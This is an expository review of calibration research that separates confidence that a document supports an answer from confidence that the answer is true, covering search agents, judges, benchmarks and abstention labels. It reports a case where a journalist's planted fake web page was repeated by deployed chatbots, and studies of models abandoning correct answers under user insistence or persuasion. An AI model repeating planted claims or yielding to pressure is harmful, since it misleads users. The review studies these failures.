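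The chance that an agent completes a task differs from the chance that its current step is right. If a task needs ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Real steps are not independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an early parsing error that carries through to later steps. An agent can also recover from a bad step by trying something else, which raises its chance of success.

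Because search agents can recover from early mistakes, their early confidence is a poor predictor of whether the final answer will be correct. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models, with up to a trillion parameters, state their confidence at each step of long research tasks. At the last step, stated confidence separated correct from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60.

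The likely reason is that agents often abandon one line of search for another. On BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained an explicit change of direction, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. Confidence before the last change had almost no correlation with the result, but the correlation rose steadily afterwards. Compared with the average over the first 70% of a run, final confidence was 15 points higher in correct runs and 6 points lower in wrong ones. Li and colleagues found that restarting a finished run with low final confidence worked better than interrupting a run midway.

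Some researchers apply the term "calibration" to an agent's decision to stop searching. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) counts an agent as calibrated if it answers only when the evidence it has found is clear and sufficient. This standard depends on the evidence in the agent's context and not on whether the answer is true.

### Correcting an earlier answer

A search agent's context may already contain its own wrong answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) first recorded wrong answers that four open models gave to BrowseComp-Plus questions without documents. They then put each model's wrong answer back into the conversation and supplied passages that contained the correct one. In one version, the model's previous turn stated the wrong answer flatly ("The answer is X"). In another, the user said, "I'm certain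 the answer is X. Please confirm it." The passages stayed the same across versions. The table shows how often each model then answered correctly.

| Model | No earlier answer | Model's own flat statement | User insists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 73% | 57% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95% | 93% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 94% | 90% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 96% | 95% | 94% |

Three of the models almost always corrected their own flat statements when the passages contained the right answer. Nemotron repeated the wrong answer 27% of the time after its own statement and 49% after the user insisted on it. When the user's insistence made gpt-oss less accurate, it more often declined to answer (8% of replies) than accepted the user's claim (5%).

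The two wordings had opposite effects on abstention when the passages were on topic but lacked the answer. Insistence raised gpt-oss's abstention rate by 41 points. Social pressure may have little to do with this increase, because the insisting user also asks for confirmation, and replying that the claim can't be confirmed counts as abstaining. The speaker and the wording changed along with the request, so Pagadala and colleagues can't separate their effects. Testing a user who insists but asks an ordinary question would help separate them.

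Gemma abstained 32 points less often when it was shown its own earlier claim as a flat statement. It had declined to answer in 383 cases when it had only the unhelpful passages, and in 160 of these it gave the claim's wrong answer once the claim was added. The claim was a guess Gemma had made without documents, so it added no new evidence. The study did not measure confidence, but an agent that changes "I don't know" to an answer for this reason is treating its own guess as support.

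Search agents sometimes fail to open sources that contain the answer, and sometimes keep searching after they have it. In a smaller experiment with live searching, on about 25 questions per model, the researchers placed a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results. Qwen3.5 and Nemotron still opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. Putting the decisive passage in the context raised Qwen3.5's accuracy by 51 points and Nemotron's by 22, compared with an unhelpful passage. But in 19 of 51 runs with the decisive passage in context, Nemotron searched until it reached its limit and returned no answer.

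### Calibration at each turn

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, measure how calibration changes during a conversation with ECE@T, the ordinary ECE calculated only on answers given at turn T. They asked three small models factual questions and then tried to persuade the models to change their answers in later messages. They took confidence from token probabilities and judged correctness against reference answers.

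For Llama-3.1-8B, the error rose from the first turn to the second on trivia questions (0.06 to 0.26), science questions (0.07 to 0.22) and search queries (0.24 to 0.35). The model became overconfident, and it changed right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse. In about 24% of the conversations in which its confidence rose, it had moved from a right answer to a wrong one.

Pooling all the turns would have hidden much of this. The pooled ECE of 0.09 on trivia looks like decent calibration because it mixes the second turn with the others. The model can tell which turn it is on before it answers, so it is reasonable to ask for calibration within each turn.

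Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe to estimate confidence from the model's hidden states. Its training target was the accuracy of similar answers at the same turn. On trivia, its ECE was 0.05 at the first turn and 0.02 at the second. A version trained on accuracy pooled across turns had an ECE of 0.21 at the second turn, so separating the turns accounted for most of the gain at that turn. They trained the probe on conversations in which a user tries to change the model's mind, so it may need retraining for users who offer good corrections. Each conversation ended once the model changed its answer, so results for later turns cover only conversations in which it had not yet done so.

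### Persuasion, reading and action

Long contexts can change a model's views even when nobody is arguing with it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions before and after a long task. In the persuasion task, another model spent ten rounds trying to change the first model's position on a moral dilemma or a safety question. In the reading task, the model read political texts of up to 80,000 words, with no instruction to change its position.

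The study measured both what a model said and what it did. For instance, a model that states support for veganism might still choose a non-vegan restaurant when given a booking task. The table shows how often the models' statements and actions changed in the version of the persuasion task that relied on facts.

| Model | Persuasion: stated position | Persuasion: action | Reading: stated position | Reading: action |
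|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73% | 43% | 14% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27% | 38% | 18% | 18% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24% | 19% | 7% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 25% | 12% | 9% |

Persuasion had much larger effects than reading, but the two are hard to compare directly because the reading task used political survey questions instead of moral and safety ones. GPT-5 changed what it said far more often than what it did, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions more often under persuasion. In longer conversations, stated positions mostly changed in the early rounds but actions kept changing in later ones, so a user who checked only the model's stated view would miss some of the change.

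Models' stated positions changed less when they did their own web research than when they read long texts. GPT-5's changed by only 2%. The research agent mostly kept short excerpts and summaries, so far less of the original text entered the context.

To find which parts of a text changed a model's positions, Geng and colleagues hid up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic. Given a set of conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position on 90% of the selected questions with nothing hidden and on 83% to 90% with those sentences hidden. The researchers conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than specific information about the topic. But the closest sentences alone produced changes on 77% to 90% of the questions, so for this model either those sentences or the rest of the text had nearly the full effect.

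These experiments measure how much a model's views change, not whether the model is calibrated. Most of the questions have no agreed answer, and a model that reads a good argument may have reason to change its view. The experiments are still relevant to factual questions, because an agent's confidence after hours of work may depend on material it read for another purpose.

### A planted web page

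In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how easily a deployed assistant can pick up a false claim. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool* (2026) recounts that he posted an invented article on his own website. The article ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs and cited a championship that doesn't exist. Gizmodo reported that chatbots were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Gemini and the AI summaries above Google's search results reproduced the text almost word for word. ChatGPT also picked it up, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Google's summary later changed to say that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. The OECD lists the case in its monitor of AI incidents as *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026).

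The assistants that repeated the claim reported their source accurately, so their answers were right by the context label and wrong by the world label. The error was hard to catch because few other pages, if any, could have contradicted the article. But the assistants could have taken into account that the man was ranking himself first on his own website. Like the testimony of Laplace's lying witness, his page should raise the claim's probability only a little.

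Assistants did better with more familiar falsehoods. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. Assistants may have done better with these stories because fact-checkers have often already written about state propaganda, so a search can find the correction along with the claim.

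## How evaluations mix the two standards

A researcher who turned the invented hot-dog article into a test question would have to decide whether to count repeating its claim as right or wrong. Published tests differ on this.

FaithEval (2024) has about 4,900 problems, each with a question and one or more passages. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of problem in it. In the first, the passages lack the answer. In the second, different passages support different answers. In the third, called the counterfactual task, the passage contradicts common sense or well-known facts, and a response is correct if it contains the passage's answer. Repeating a false document therefore counts as correct in this task. It also counts as correct in NQ-Swap, the questions with substituted answers on which Kuleshova and colleagues tested the "dark space", but as an error in ClashEval.

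So two researchers can record opposite results for the same model behavior. When Luo and colleagues gave recent models FaithEval's documents, they counted keeping the remembered answer as resistance to a false claim, while FaithEval's own scoring counts it as a failure to follow the passage. Similarly, when a problem's passage lacks the answer, the expected response is that the answer is unknown, so a model that supplies the true answer from memory loses the point.

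Whether the correct label should come from the context or from the world depends on the question. Someone who asks what a contract says wants its terms, including the unusual ones, while someone who asks for the maximum dose of a drug wants the true figure. But the choice of label also determines the calibration result.

### The same ten answers scored twice

Suppose a model answers ten questions, each with a document that gives a false answer. It gives five answers with a confidence of 0.8. Four of these repeat the document, and one is the true answer from memory. It gives the other five with a confidence of 0.6, and three of these repeat the document while two are true.

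| | Context label (as in FaithEval and NQ-Swap) | World label (as in ClashEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at confidence 0.8 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Correct at confidence 0.6 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 30% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.40 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.38 |

Both columns use the same answers and confidence numbers. The model is perfectly calibrated against the context label but badly overconfident against the world label, where its more confident answers are less likely to be true. Changing every 0.8 to 0.2 and every 0.6 to 0.4 would swap the two ECEs.

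### Three standards in *HalluLens*

Researchers often use "hallucination" for both kinds of error. Bang and colleagues try to separate them by what each test compares an answer with. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input context. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the model's training data, and the context neither supports nor refutes it. They treat factuality, which is correctness according to outside sources, as separate from hallucination.

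Their example is a question about the Summer Olympics, asked in December 2024, when the most recent Games had been in Paris. The last row of the table follows from the same definitions but is not in their example.

| Situation | Model's answer | Supported by context | Supported by training data | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document; training data ends in September 2023 | The latest Games were in Tokyo | No document | Yes | No |
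| No document | The latest Games were in Cape Town | No document | No | No |
| The document puts the 2024 Games on Mars | Paris | No | Not tested | Yes |
| The document puts the 2024 Games on Mars | Mars | Yes | Not tested | No |

By these definitions, "Cape Town" and "Paris" are hallucinations, while "Tokyo" and "Mars" are not. The context and world labels alone would not explain the Tokyo answer. It is false, but the error did not come from a document the model was given. The model's training text was accurate during training and has since gone out of date. A model that is 95% sure of Tokyo is like one that relies on the travel guide, except that its source is old training data.

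The training-data standard is hard to apply because outsiders rarely know exactly what a model was trained on. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data. In PreciseWikiQA, one of their three new tests, a language model writes 5,000 short questions and answers from Wikipedia pages, and another model grades replies against those answers. Since Wikipedia is mostly accurate, these grades should nearly always match the grades the replies would get if checked against the world. For LongWiki, which asks for long answers, they leave out web search because newer pages could contradict what a model had learned. NonExistentRefusal asks about invented species, medicines and businesses, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. Any detail a model gives about these is both false and absent from its training data. These tests therefore separate extrinsic hallucination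 from factual error mainly when facts have changed, even though the distinction is clear in principle.

The same confusion affects how researchers classify older tests. Surveys often list TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, as a hallucination benchmark. Bang and colleagues argue that it measures factuality, because a model that repeats a popular myth may be reproducing its training data accurately. By their definition, such a model has made a factual error but has not hallucinated.

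For intrinsic hallucination, HalluLens recommends three existing tests. One uses summaries of news articles, and another uses questions with factually accurate reference documents. The third, FaithEval, is the only one whose documents are deliberately false or contradictory, so it is the only one likely to produce many answers that are supported by the documents but untrue.

### What the single FACTS score hides

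The FACTS suite keeps the standards apart and then averages them. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, combine four tests:

- **Grounding** gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and tells it to use nothing else. Model judges check whether the long answer stays within the document.
- **Parametric** asks 2,104 questions without documents or search. Wikipedia contains all the answers, and five open models had failed every question.
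- **Search** asks 1,884 questions that usually require several searches. All the models use the same search engine.
- **Multimodal** asks about images.

Grounding uses the context label, while Parametric and Search use a world label because they compare answers with reference answers that people have checked. Multimodal combines both standards in one verdict. A reply fails if it contradicts the image, common knowledge or a list of facts written by people, so a failure does not show whether the model misread the image or was wrong about the world.

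The FACTS score is the plain average of the four accuracies, in percent.

| Model | FACTS score | Grounding | Parametric | Search | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 46.9 |
| o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 39.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 39.2 |

o3 and Claude 4.5 Opus have nearly the same overall score, but o3 scores 26 points lower on staying within a document and 26 points higher on recalling facts. Claude 4.5 Opus is clearly the better choice for answering from company manuals, but the overall score doesn't show this. It also doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro scored five points lower than its predecessor on grounding, because its overall score was almost seven points higher.

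An average like this is a poor target for confidence. If o3 had stated 52% confidence for every answer, its confidence would have matched its FACTS score, but it would have been about 16 points too high on grounding and 23 points too low on search.

Accuracy alone also rewards guessing over declining to answer when unsure. On the parametric questions, o3 was right 57.0% of the time and GPT-5 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the questions and o3 only 1.9%, so GPT-5 was right more often when it answered (64.3% against 58.2%). Cheng and colleagues publish these extra figures and say that the separate scores give the fullest picture. Even the separate scores can't show what a model does when its document is wrong, because each test has its own questions and no answer gets both labels.

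### An answer key the model never saw

Tests without documents can also confuse support with truth. Many researchers test hallucination detectors on question sets that come with a short answer key. A language model answers the questions, and a program or another model compares each answer with the key and marks it as a hallucination or not. Neither the answering model nor the detector sees the key, so agreement with the key is not the context label, because a model can't follow or ignore a text it never received. The mistake is similar, though, because the grader treats anything missing from the key as false.

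Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two possible standards as formulas. R is the answer key and c is any claim in the answer *a*. R ⊨ c means that the key establishes the claim, R ⊭ c that it doesn't, and R ⊨ ¬c that it contradicts the claim. Each label is 1 for a hallucination:

y_faith = 1 if, for some claim c, R ⊭ c

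y_fact = 1 if, for some claim c, R ⊨ ¬c, or c is a specific factual claim and is false.

Suppose the key for the Suez question is "1869". The formulas give the same result for the answers "1869", "1859", and "1869, under the direction of Gustave Eiffel", the last of which adds a false detail. They give different results for "1869, after about ten years of digging". The addition is true but isn't in the key, so y_faith marks a hallucination and y_fact does not.

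To measure how often this happens, they took 300 questions from three datasets and collected an answer to each from Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. One person labelled all 900 answers by the factual standard, consulting outside sources when the answer key was not enough. A second person independently labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.81). By these labels, 499 answers were correct and 401 contained a factual error.

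Seven model judges then graded the same answers with different prompts. With one prompt, they judged, in effect, whether the key supported the answer, and with another, whether the answer was factually correct. The table shows each judge's total errors across the three answering models.

| Judge | Correct answers marked as hallucinations (of 499): support prompt | Factual prompt | Faulty answers missed (of 401): support prompt | Factual prompt |
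|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 76 | 4 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 | 95 | 48 | 122 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 58 | 15 | 66 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 26 | 108 | 260 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 181 | 51 | 61 | 136 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 | 65 | 50 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 54 | 43 | 58 |

With the support prompt, GPT-5.4 marked three-quarters of the correct answers as hallucinations. Claude Opus 4.7, another of the strongest judges, marked only a sixth of them, apparently because it applied the same instruction less literally. Using a stronger judge therefore doesn't guarantee the intended label. The factual prompt reduced these false alarms for every judge, but with it the small Llama model missed most of the real errors.

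The factual prompt was also more structured than the support prompt, which might have explained its advantage. Valjakka and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5-mini a structured version of the support prompt and a short version of the factual one. They detected an effect from changing the standard but not from changing the structure.

They also tested the explanation by removing the extra material from answers and regrading them with the support prompt. The share of correct answers marked as hallucinations fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Forty-five verdicts changed from wrong to right and four changed from right to wrong, which implies that the test included only about 140 correct answers. Additions absent from the key caused more than half of the false alarms, and the rest had some other cause.

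These errors could badly distort a calibration study's results. About 55% of the 900 answers were correct, so a model that gave each answer 55% confidence would have been calibrated on average. With the support prompt, GPT-5.4 accepted only 122 of the 900 answers (14%), which would have made that model look overconfident by 42 points. With the factual prompt, it accepted 52%, which would have made the model look overconfident by only three points.

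Several well-known papers on hallucination detection label answers by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with the key in the same order. Their thresholds for a correct answer range from 0.3 to 0.5. ROUGE-L missed almost half of the faulty answers among the 900, even with thresholds fitted to the human labels. An entailment model, which checks whether the key logically implies the answer, wrongly marked 468 of the 499 correct answers as hallucinations.

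Valjakka and colleagues do not object to support as a standard for summaries or RAG, where the model is given the text. Their evidence comes from three small answering models and short English keys, and longer keys would presumably omit fewer true details.

### Whether uncertainty measures carry over

An uncertainty measure that predicts false answers may not predict unsupported ones. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 uncertainty measures on one grounding task and three knowledge tasks.

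The knowledge tasks were the three from *HalluLens*. The grounding task was RAGTruth, in which people had marked every part of a response that the supplied text contradicted or did not support. A response counted as a hallucination if it had at least one marked part, even if the marked statement was true. Because the human labels apply only to particular responses, the researchers could not generate new responses. Instead, they ran the original responses back through the models that had written them and recorded each token's probability. This limited the study to three older models (Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B).

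On PreciseWikiQA's short factual questions, all six families of measures separated hallucinated responses from sound ones better than chance on average, and those based on token probabilities did best. On RAGTruth, the average AUROCs were much closer to chance (0.5).

For the larger Llama model on RAGTruth, the best predictor was not a measure of uncertainty at all. It was the number of tokens in the response:

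| Signal, Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Length of the response | 0.75 |
| AttentionScore, computed from the model's attention weights | 0.69 |
| Model's own judgment of whether its response is true, from sampled replies | 0.67 |
| Same judgment, from token probabilities | 0.63 |

Length probably predicts so well because a response is labeled hallucinated if it contains at least one unsupported claim, and longer responses tend to make more claims. If each claim has a 5% chance of lacking support, independently of the others, a response with five claims has a 23% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, and a response with thirty has a 79% chance. In the data, the share of hallucinated responses rose from 27% among the shortest fifth to 85% among the longest. When Agnimo and colleagues compared only responses of similar length, the AUROC of length fell to between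 0.54 and 0.57. A measure could therefore seem to detect poor grounding only because it grows with length. AttentionScore adds up contributions from individual tokens and was fairly strongly correlated with length (0.61), though it also worked within some of the length groups.

Rankings of the measures hardly carried over from one task to another. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they put every pair in the same order, −1 if they reverse every pair, and 0 if they agree on half. For a given model, τ between tasks averaged only 0.09 to 0.13, so about 55% of pairs kept their order. When the task stayed the same and the model changed, τ was 0.71 on LongWiki and 0.66 on PreciseWikiQA, but 0.34 on RAGTruth and 0.30 on NonExistentRefusal. A developer who picks the best measure on trivia questions has almost no reason to expect it to be best at detecting claims that a document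 doesn't support.

The choice of label can't fully explain the results, because the tasks differ in other ways. RAGTruth has long inputs and responses, while PreciseWikiQA has short questions and answers. The three knowledge tasks also differ from each other, since one tests only whether a model rejects a false premise. Applying both labels to the same responses would isolate the effect of the label.

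One of the study's checks shows why calibration is more sensitive than ranking to the choice of judge. A second judge model graded the long answers in LongWiki more leniently than the first, but the comparison of uncertainty measures barely changed because both judges put the answers in much the same order of quality. ECE also depends on the share of answers judged correct, so a more lenient judge would have changed it.

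### How rarely researchers test grounding

Researchers rarely test uncertainty measures against both standards. If they usually did, the *HalluLens* and RAGTruth results might matter less. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) classified 159 papers on uncertainty in language models by prediction target. A few had more than one.

| Target | Question | Papers |
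|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does the answer match a reference answer? | 146 |
| Grounding | Does the context support the answer, or did the model rely on it? | 11 |
| Faithfulness | Do the model's own signals of uncertainty agree? | 6 |
| Underspecification | Does the question have a clear, answerable meaning? | 3 |

Correctness was a target in 92% of the surveyed papers and grounding in 7%. Of the correctness papers, 81 reported only how well the measure ranked answers, which does not measure calibration. For grounding, the survey lists measures of ranking and of yes/no decisions, but none of calibration. The ECE that Fadeeva and colleagues reported against support labels is therefore rare.

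The grounding category also combines two properties: whether the context supports an answer and whether the model relied on the context to produce it. A model's answer can agree with a document that had no influence on it. If the guide gave 1869 and the model would have said 1869 anyway, the context supports the answer whether or not the model relied on the guide. Liang and colleagues note that most methods in this category measure reliance, often through attention to the context, but the tests score them against labels of support. A method that correctly detected that the model had ignored the guide could therefore lose points, because the guide still supports the answer.

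Papers also differ in what they count as correct. Some require an exact match with the reference answer, others accept any answer with the same meaning, and many don't state their rule, so results reported under the same name may not be comparable.

### Judges that overrule the answer key

Judges relied too heavily on the answer key in the labelling study, but they can also rely on it too little. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether model judges still follow the key when it contradicts what they learned in training.

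One study took questions from four datasets and replaced the correct answer in each key with either a random answer of the same type from the same dataset or a plausible wrong answer written by GPT-5. Each question had one reply that matched the original key and one that matched the altered key, and thirteen judges had to grade both replies by the key they received. For example, if the altered key gave 1859 instead of 1869 as the year the Suez Canal opened, a judge should mark "The canal opened in 1859" as correct. A judge that always gave the same verdict would score 50%.

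The table shows how accurately five of the judges followed the key on SciQ, a set of school science questions. The two starting figures for each judge differ because the two kinds of replacement used different wrong replies.

| Judge | True key → random wrong key | True key → plausible wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
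| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, with reasoning | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

The judges' most common error was rejecting replies that matched the altered key. Their own knowledge seems to be the cause. When Lee and colleagues altered a key to agree with a judge's mistaken belief, the judge followed the altered key as well as the original. Altered keys that named famous people also caused more errors than those that named obscure people.

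They describe this as a fundamental limitation of model judges, and they found that more detailed instructions, examples and requests to reason step by step did not solve it. But their results suggest that the problem is serious for older and cheaper judges and small for the best recent one they tested. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, and the version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before answering lost far less than the ordinary one.

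A judge model's reliance on its own knowledge matters most in tests like FaithEval's counterfactual task, where the expected answer is false by design. FaithEval avoids the problem for short answers by automatically checking for the expected words. If a researcher used GPT-4o to grade longer replies in such a test, GPT-4o would mark many faithful replies as wrong. The researcher would believe the results measured agreement with the document, but some of the labels would reflect agreement with the world instead.

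### Abstention labels and better search

To score abstention, researchers need to know whether the retrieved documents contain the answer, because declining is right if the answer is missing and a mistake otherwise. Checking every set of documents by hand would take too long, so some researchers assume that the answer is missing if a search returns none of the gold documents, which are those that a search benchmark's annotators have marked as relevant to the question.

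Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, tested the shortcut on 858 questions from conversations, using four search methods of increasing quality. For each question, the language model phi-4 judged whether the five highest-ranked documents contained the core of the reference answer. Claude Opus 5.5 separately audited 250 of these document sets without knowing which search method had produced them. Among sets without a gold document, precision in the table is the share that lacked the answer, excluding sets that contained part of it. The quality score, nDCG@10, is 1 for a perfect ranking.

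| Search method | Quality (nDCG@10) | No gold document | Answer missing, by phi-4 | Precision, phi-4 | Precision, audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, latest question only | 0.18 | 72% | 45% | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Keywords, whole conversation | 0.44 | 35% | 18% | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Keywords, with expanded questions | 0.55 | 23% | 8% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Expanded questions plus search by meaning | 0.59 | 18% | 5% | 0.10 | 0.21 |

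With the best search method, only a tenth to a fifth of the supposedly unanswerable cases were really unanswerable. For example, one user asked why glucose meters don't pick up other sugars. The search missed the gold document but found another with the same explanation, about an enzyme that reacts only with glucose. Treating this question as unanswerable because the gold document was missing would reward a model for refusing to answer and penalise it for answering correctly.

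Much of the decline occurs because good searches seldom miss the answer altogether, so gaps in the gold list account for a growing share of the cases without a gold document. But the shortcut also became worse at distinguishing insufficient sets from sufficient ones. With the weakest search method, the share of insufficient sets it flagged was 52 percentage points higher than the share of sufficient sets it flagged. With the strongest, the difference was 15 points.

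The labels that contradict the shortcut come from language models, which might have accepted documents merely for being on the right topic. To test this, Kochergin and Konovalov looked at sets without a gold document in which phi-4 had still found the answer. Qwen3-4B answered 62% to 67% of those questions correctly when given the documents, depending on which of three search methods was used, and 1% without any documents. The labelling models often labelled individual sets differently, but precision fell with better search whichever model's labels were used. Precision also fell, from 0.72 to 0.50, on a second benchmark, in which people had chosen the relevant passages during live conversations.

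The faulty labels changed the study's conclusions about confidence. With the strongest search method, the probability Qwen3-4B assigned to a question being answerable separated sufficient from insufficient documents with an AUROC of 0.72 under phi-4's labels, but close to chance under the shortcut's labels. The shortcut also made the search program's relevance score look like the best detector of missing answers, although computing that score doesn't involve reading the documents for an answer. The score looked good because it predicts whether the search found a gold document, which is what the shortcut measures. Of 258 comparisons that a study of this kind might report, 75 changed direction or statistical significance when phi-4's labels replaced the shortcut.

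### What a test of both needs

A test that distinguishes the two kinds of calibration must score every answer against both the document and the world. For each question, researchers must record the document's answer, the true answer, and the model's reply and confidence. They can then calculate both ECEs from the same replies, as in the example of ten answers.

Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, partly separates the two standards. He gave models a short brief of statistics about the area around a point in Chicago, Paris or Hanoi, and split their answers into individual claims. Each claim was labeled by its source, either the brief or the model's own knowledge, and by whether it was correct. If the Paris brief lists 79 restaurants, "over 90 restaurants" is an error in reading the brief, while an invented number of metro stations, which the brief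 doesn't cover, is a hallucination. A single accuracy score would combine these two kinds of failure.

Perez checks claims from the brief only against the brief. It checks other claims against the world, but the brief takes precedence if the two conflict. No claim gets separate labels for matching the brief and for being true. The briefs come from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-edited map, and the Chicago brief shows no supermarket within walking distance. If the volunteers had missed one, Perez would give full marks to a model that said there was none and would count it as a hallucination if a model correctly recalled the supermarket.

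ClashEval records both the true answer and the document's answer for every question, which is most of the data needed to separate the two standards. But its documents offer no evidence of their reliability beyond the claims themselves, so it can't show whether a model trusts a good source more than a bad one.

The documents must therefore come from sources of known and varied reliability, and the model must be able to judge that reliability from a publisher's name, a date or a record of past accuracy. If the documents are equally clear, researchers can then check whether the model becomes less confident that an answer is true as the sources get worse, while remaining as confident that the documents support it.

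An evaluation also needs enough questions for each kind of source. If a source is right 75% of the time, the measured accuracy of 100 answers copied from it will typically be within about nine points of 75%. That is enough to detect a model whose confidence in the source is 20 points too high, but not one whose confidence is five points too high. Halving the margin would take 400 answers for each kind of source, and people would have to check at least a sample of both labels.

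## Methods for estimating and reporting each kind of confidence

Before choosing a method, a developer has to decide whether users need to know how well a document supports an answer or how likely the answer is to be true. The users' questions usually make clear which they need.

### Which standard a user needs

Confidence should be relative to the context when a question is about what a text says. Someone who asks for a summary of a report wants to know what is in it, including the parts that are wrong. The same goes for someone who asks about the terms of a contract. Questions about fiction can be answered only from the text, because a character's age, for example, has no true value outside the story.

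Adding a fact from memory is a mistake under this standard, even when the fact is true. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) calls the mistake "internal knowledge leakage" and measures how often a model gives the correct answer when the supplied text isn't enough to work it out. A model told to use only the text should abstain in those cases.

The context standard also suits material that a model can't have learned in training, such as a company's internal rules or last week's events. *CL-bench* (2026) tests models on such material with 1,899 tasks that require new knowledge from a supplied text. GPT-5.1, the best model at the time, solved 23.7% of them. At that failure rate, a user's main worry is whether the model has understood the document.

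People who ask about medicine, law or the news usually want to know what is true, and the document is only evidence of that. A lawyer who accurately quotes a repealed statute, for instance, can lose the case.

The hardest case is a user who pastes in a page and asks when the Suez Canal opened. Because this user assumes the page is right, they don't notice that the question could be about what the page says or about when the canal actually opened. If the model reports high confidence about what the page says, the user will read it as high confidence in the actual date. Sun and colleagues conclude that forcing models to follow the context can do harm, and so can letting them trust only their memory. In their tests, conflicts between context and memory mattered little for tasks that needed little knowledge, but a great deal for tasks that needed a lot.

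You can't always tell from a score's name which standard it uses. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to rate the "factuality" of a claim from 0 to 1, but tells it to treat a claim as true if the reference text states or implies it. With the travel guide as the reference text, "The canal opened in 1859" would get a factuality score of 1.

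### Deciding how far to trust a document

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, defined "situated faithfulness" as the ability to answer a question correctly regardless of whether the accompanying document is right. They asked each question twice, once with a correct document and once with a false one, and averaged the two accuracies. Language models wrote most of the false documents, but one of the six datasets used Reddit posts in which people made real mistakes.

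A false document can't help a model answer a question, so accuracy with false documents should not exceed accuracy with no document. The highest possible score is therefore

(1 + accuracy without documents) / 2.

Huang and colleagues tested two ways of choosing between the document's answer and the model's own. In rule-based methods, the model produces both answers separately and a fixed rule picks one, such as keeping the model's own answer if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise taking the document's. In self-guided methods, the model chooses, with or without written reasoning, after a prompt warns it that the document may be wrong.

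| Method | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 59.0% | 70.8% | 47.4% |
| Document with an ordinary prompt | 51.7% | 53.9% | 51.0% |
| Rule based on confidence in the document's answer | 53.2% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| Rule based on confidence in the model's own answer | 66.9% | 74.3% | 58.7% |
| Best self-guided prompt | 69.5% | 78.1% | 55.7% |
| Highest possible score | 79.5% | 85.4% | 73.7% |

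With an ordinary prompt, both GPT models did worse than they would have by ignoring every document. Confidence in the model's own answer was a better guide than confidence in the document's answer. This fits the earlier evidence that a clear page raises confidence whether or not the page is true.

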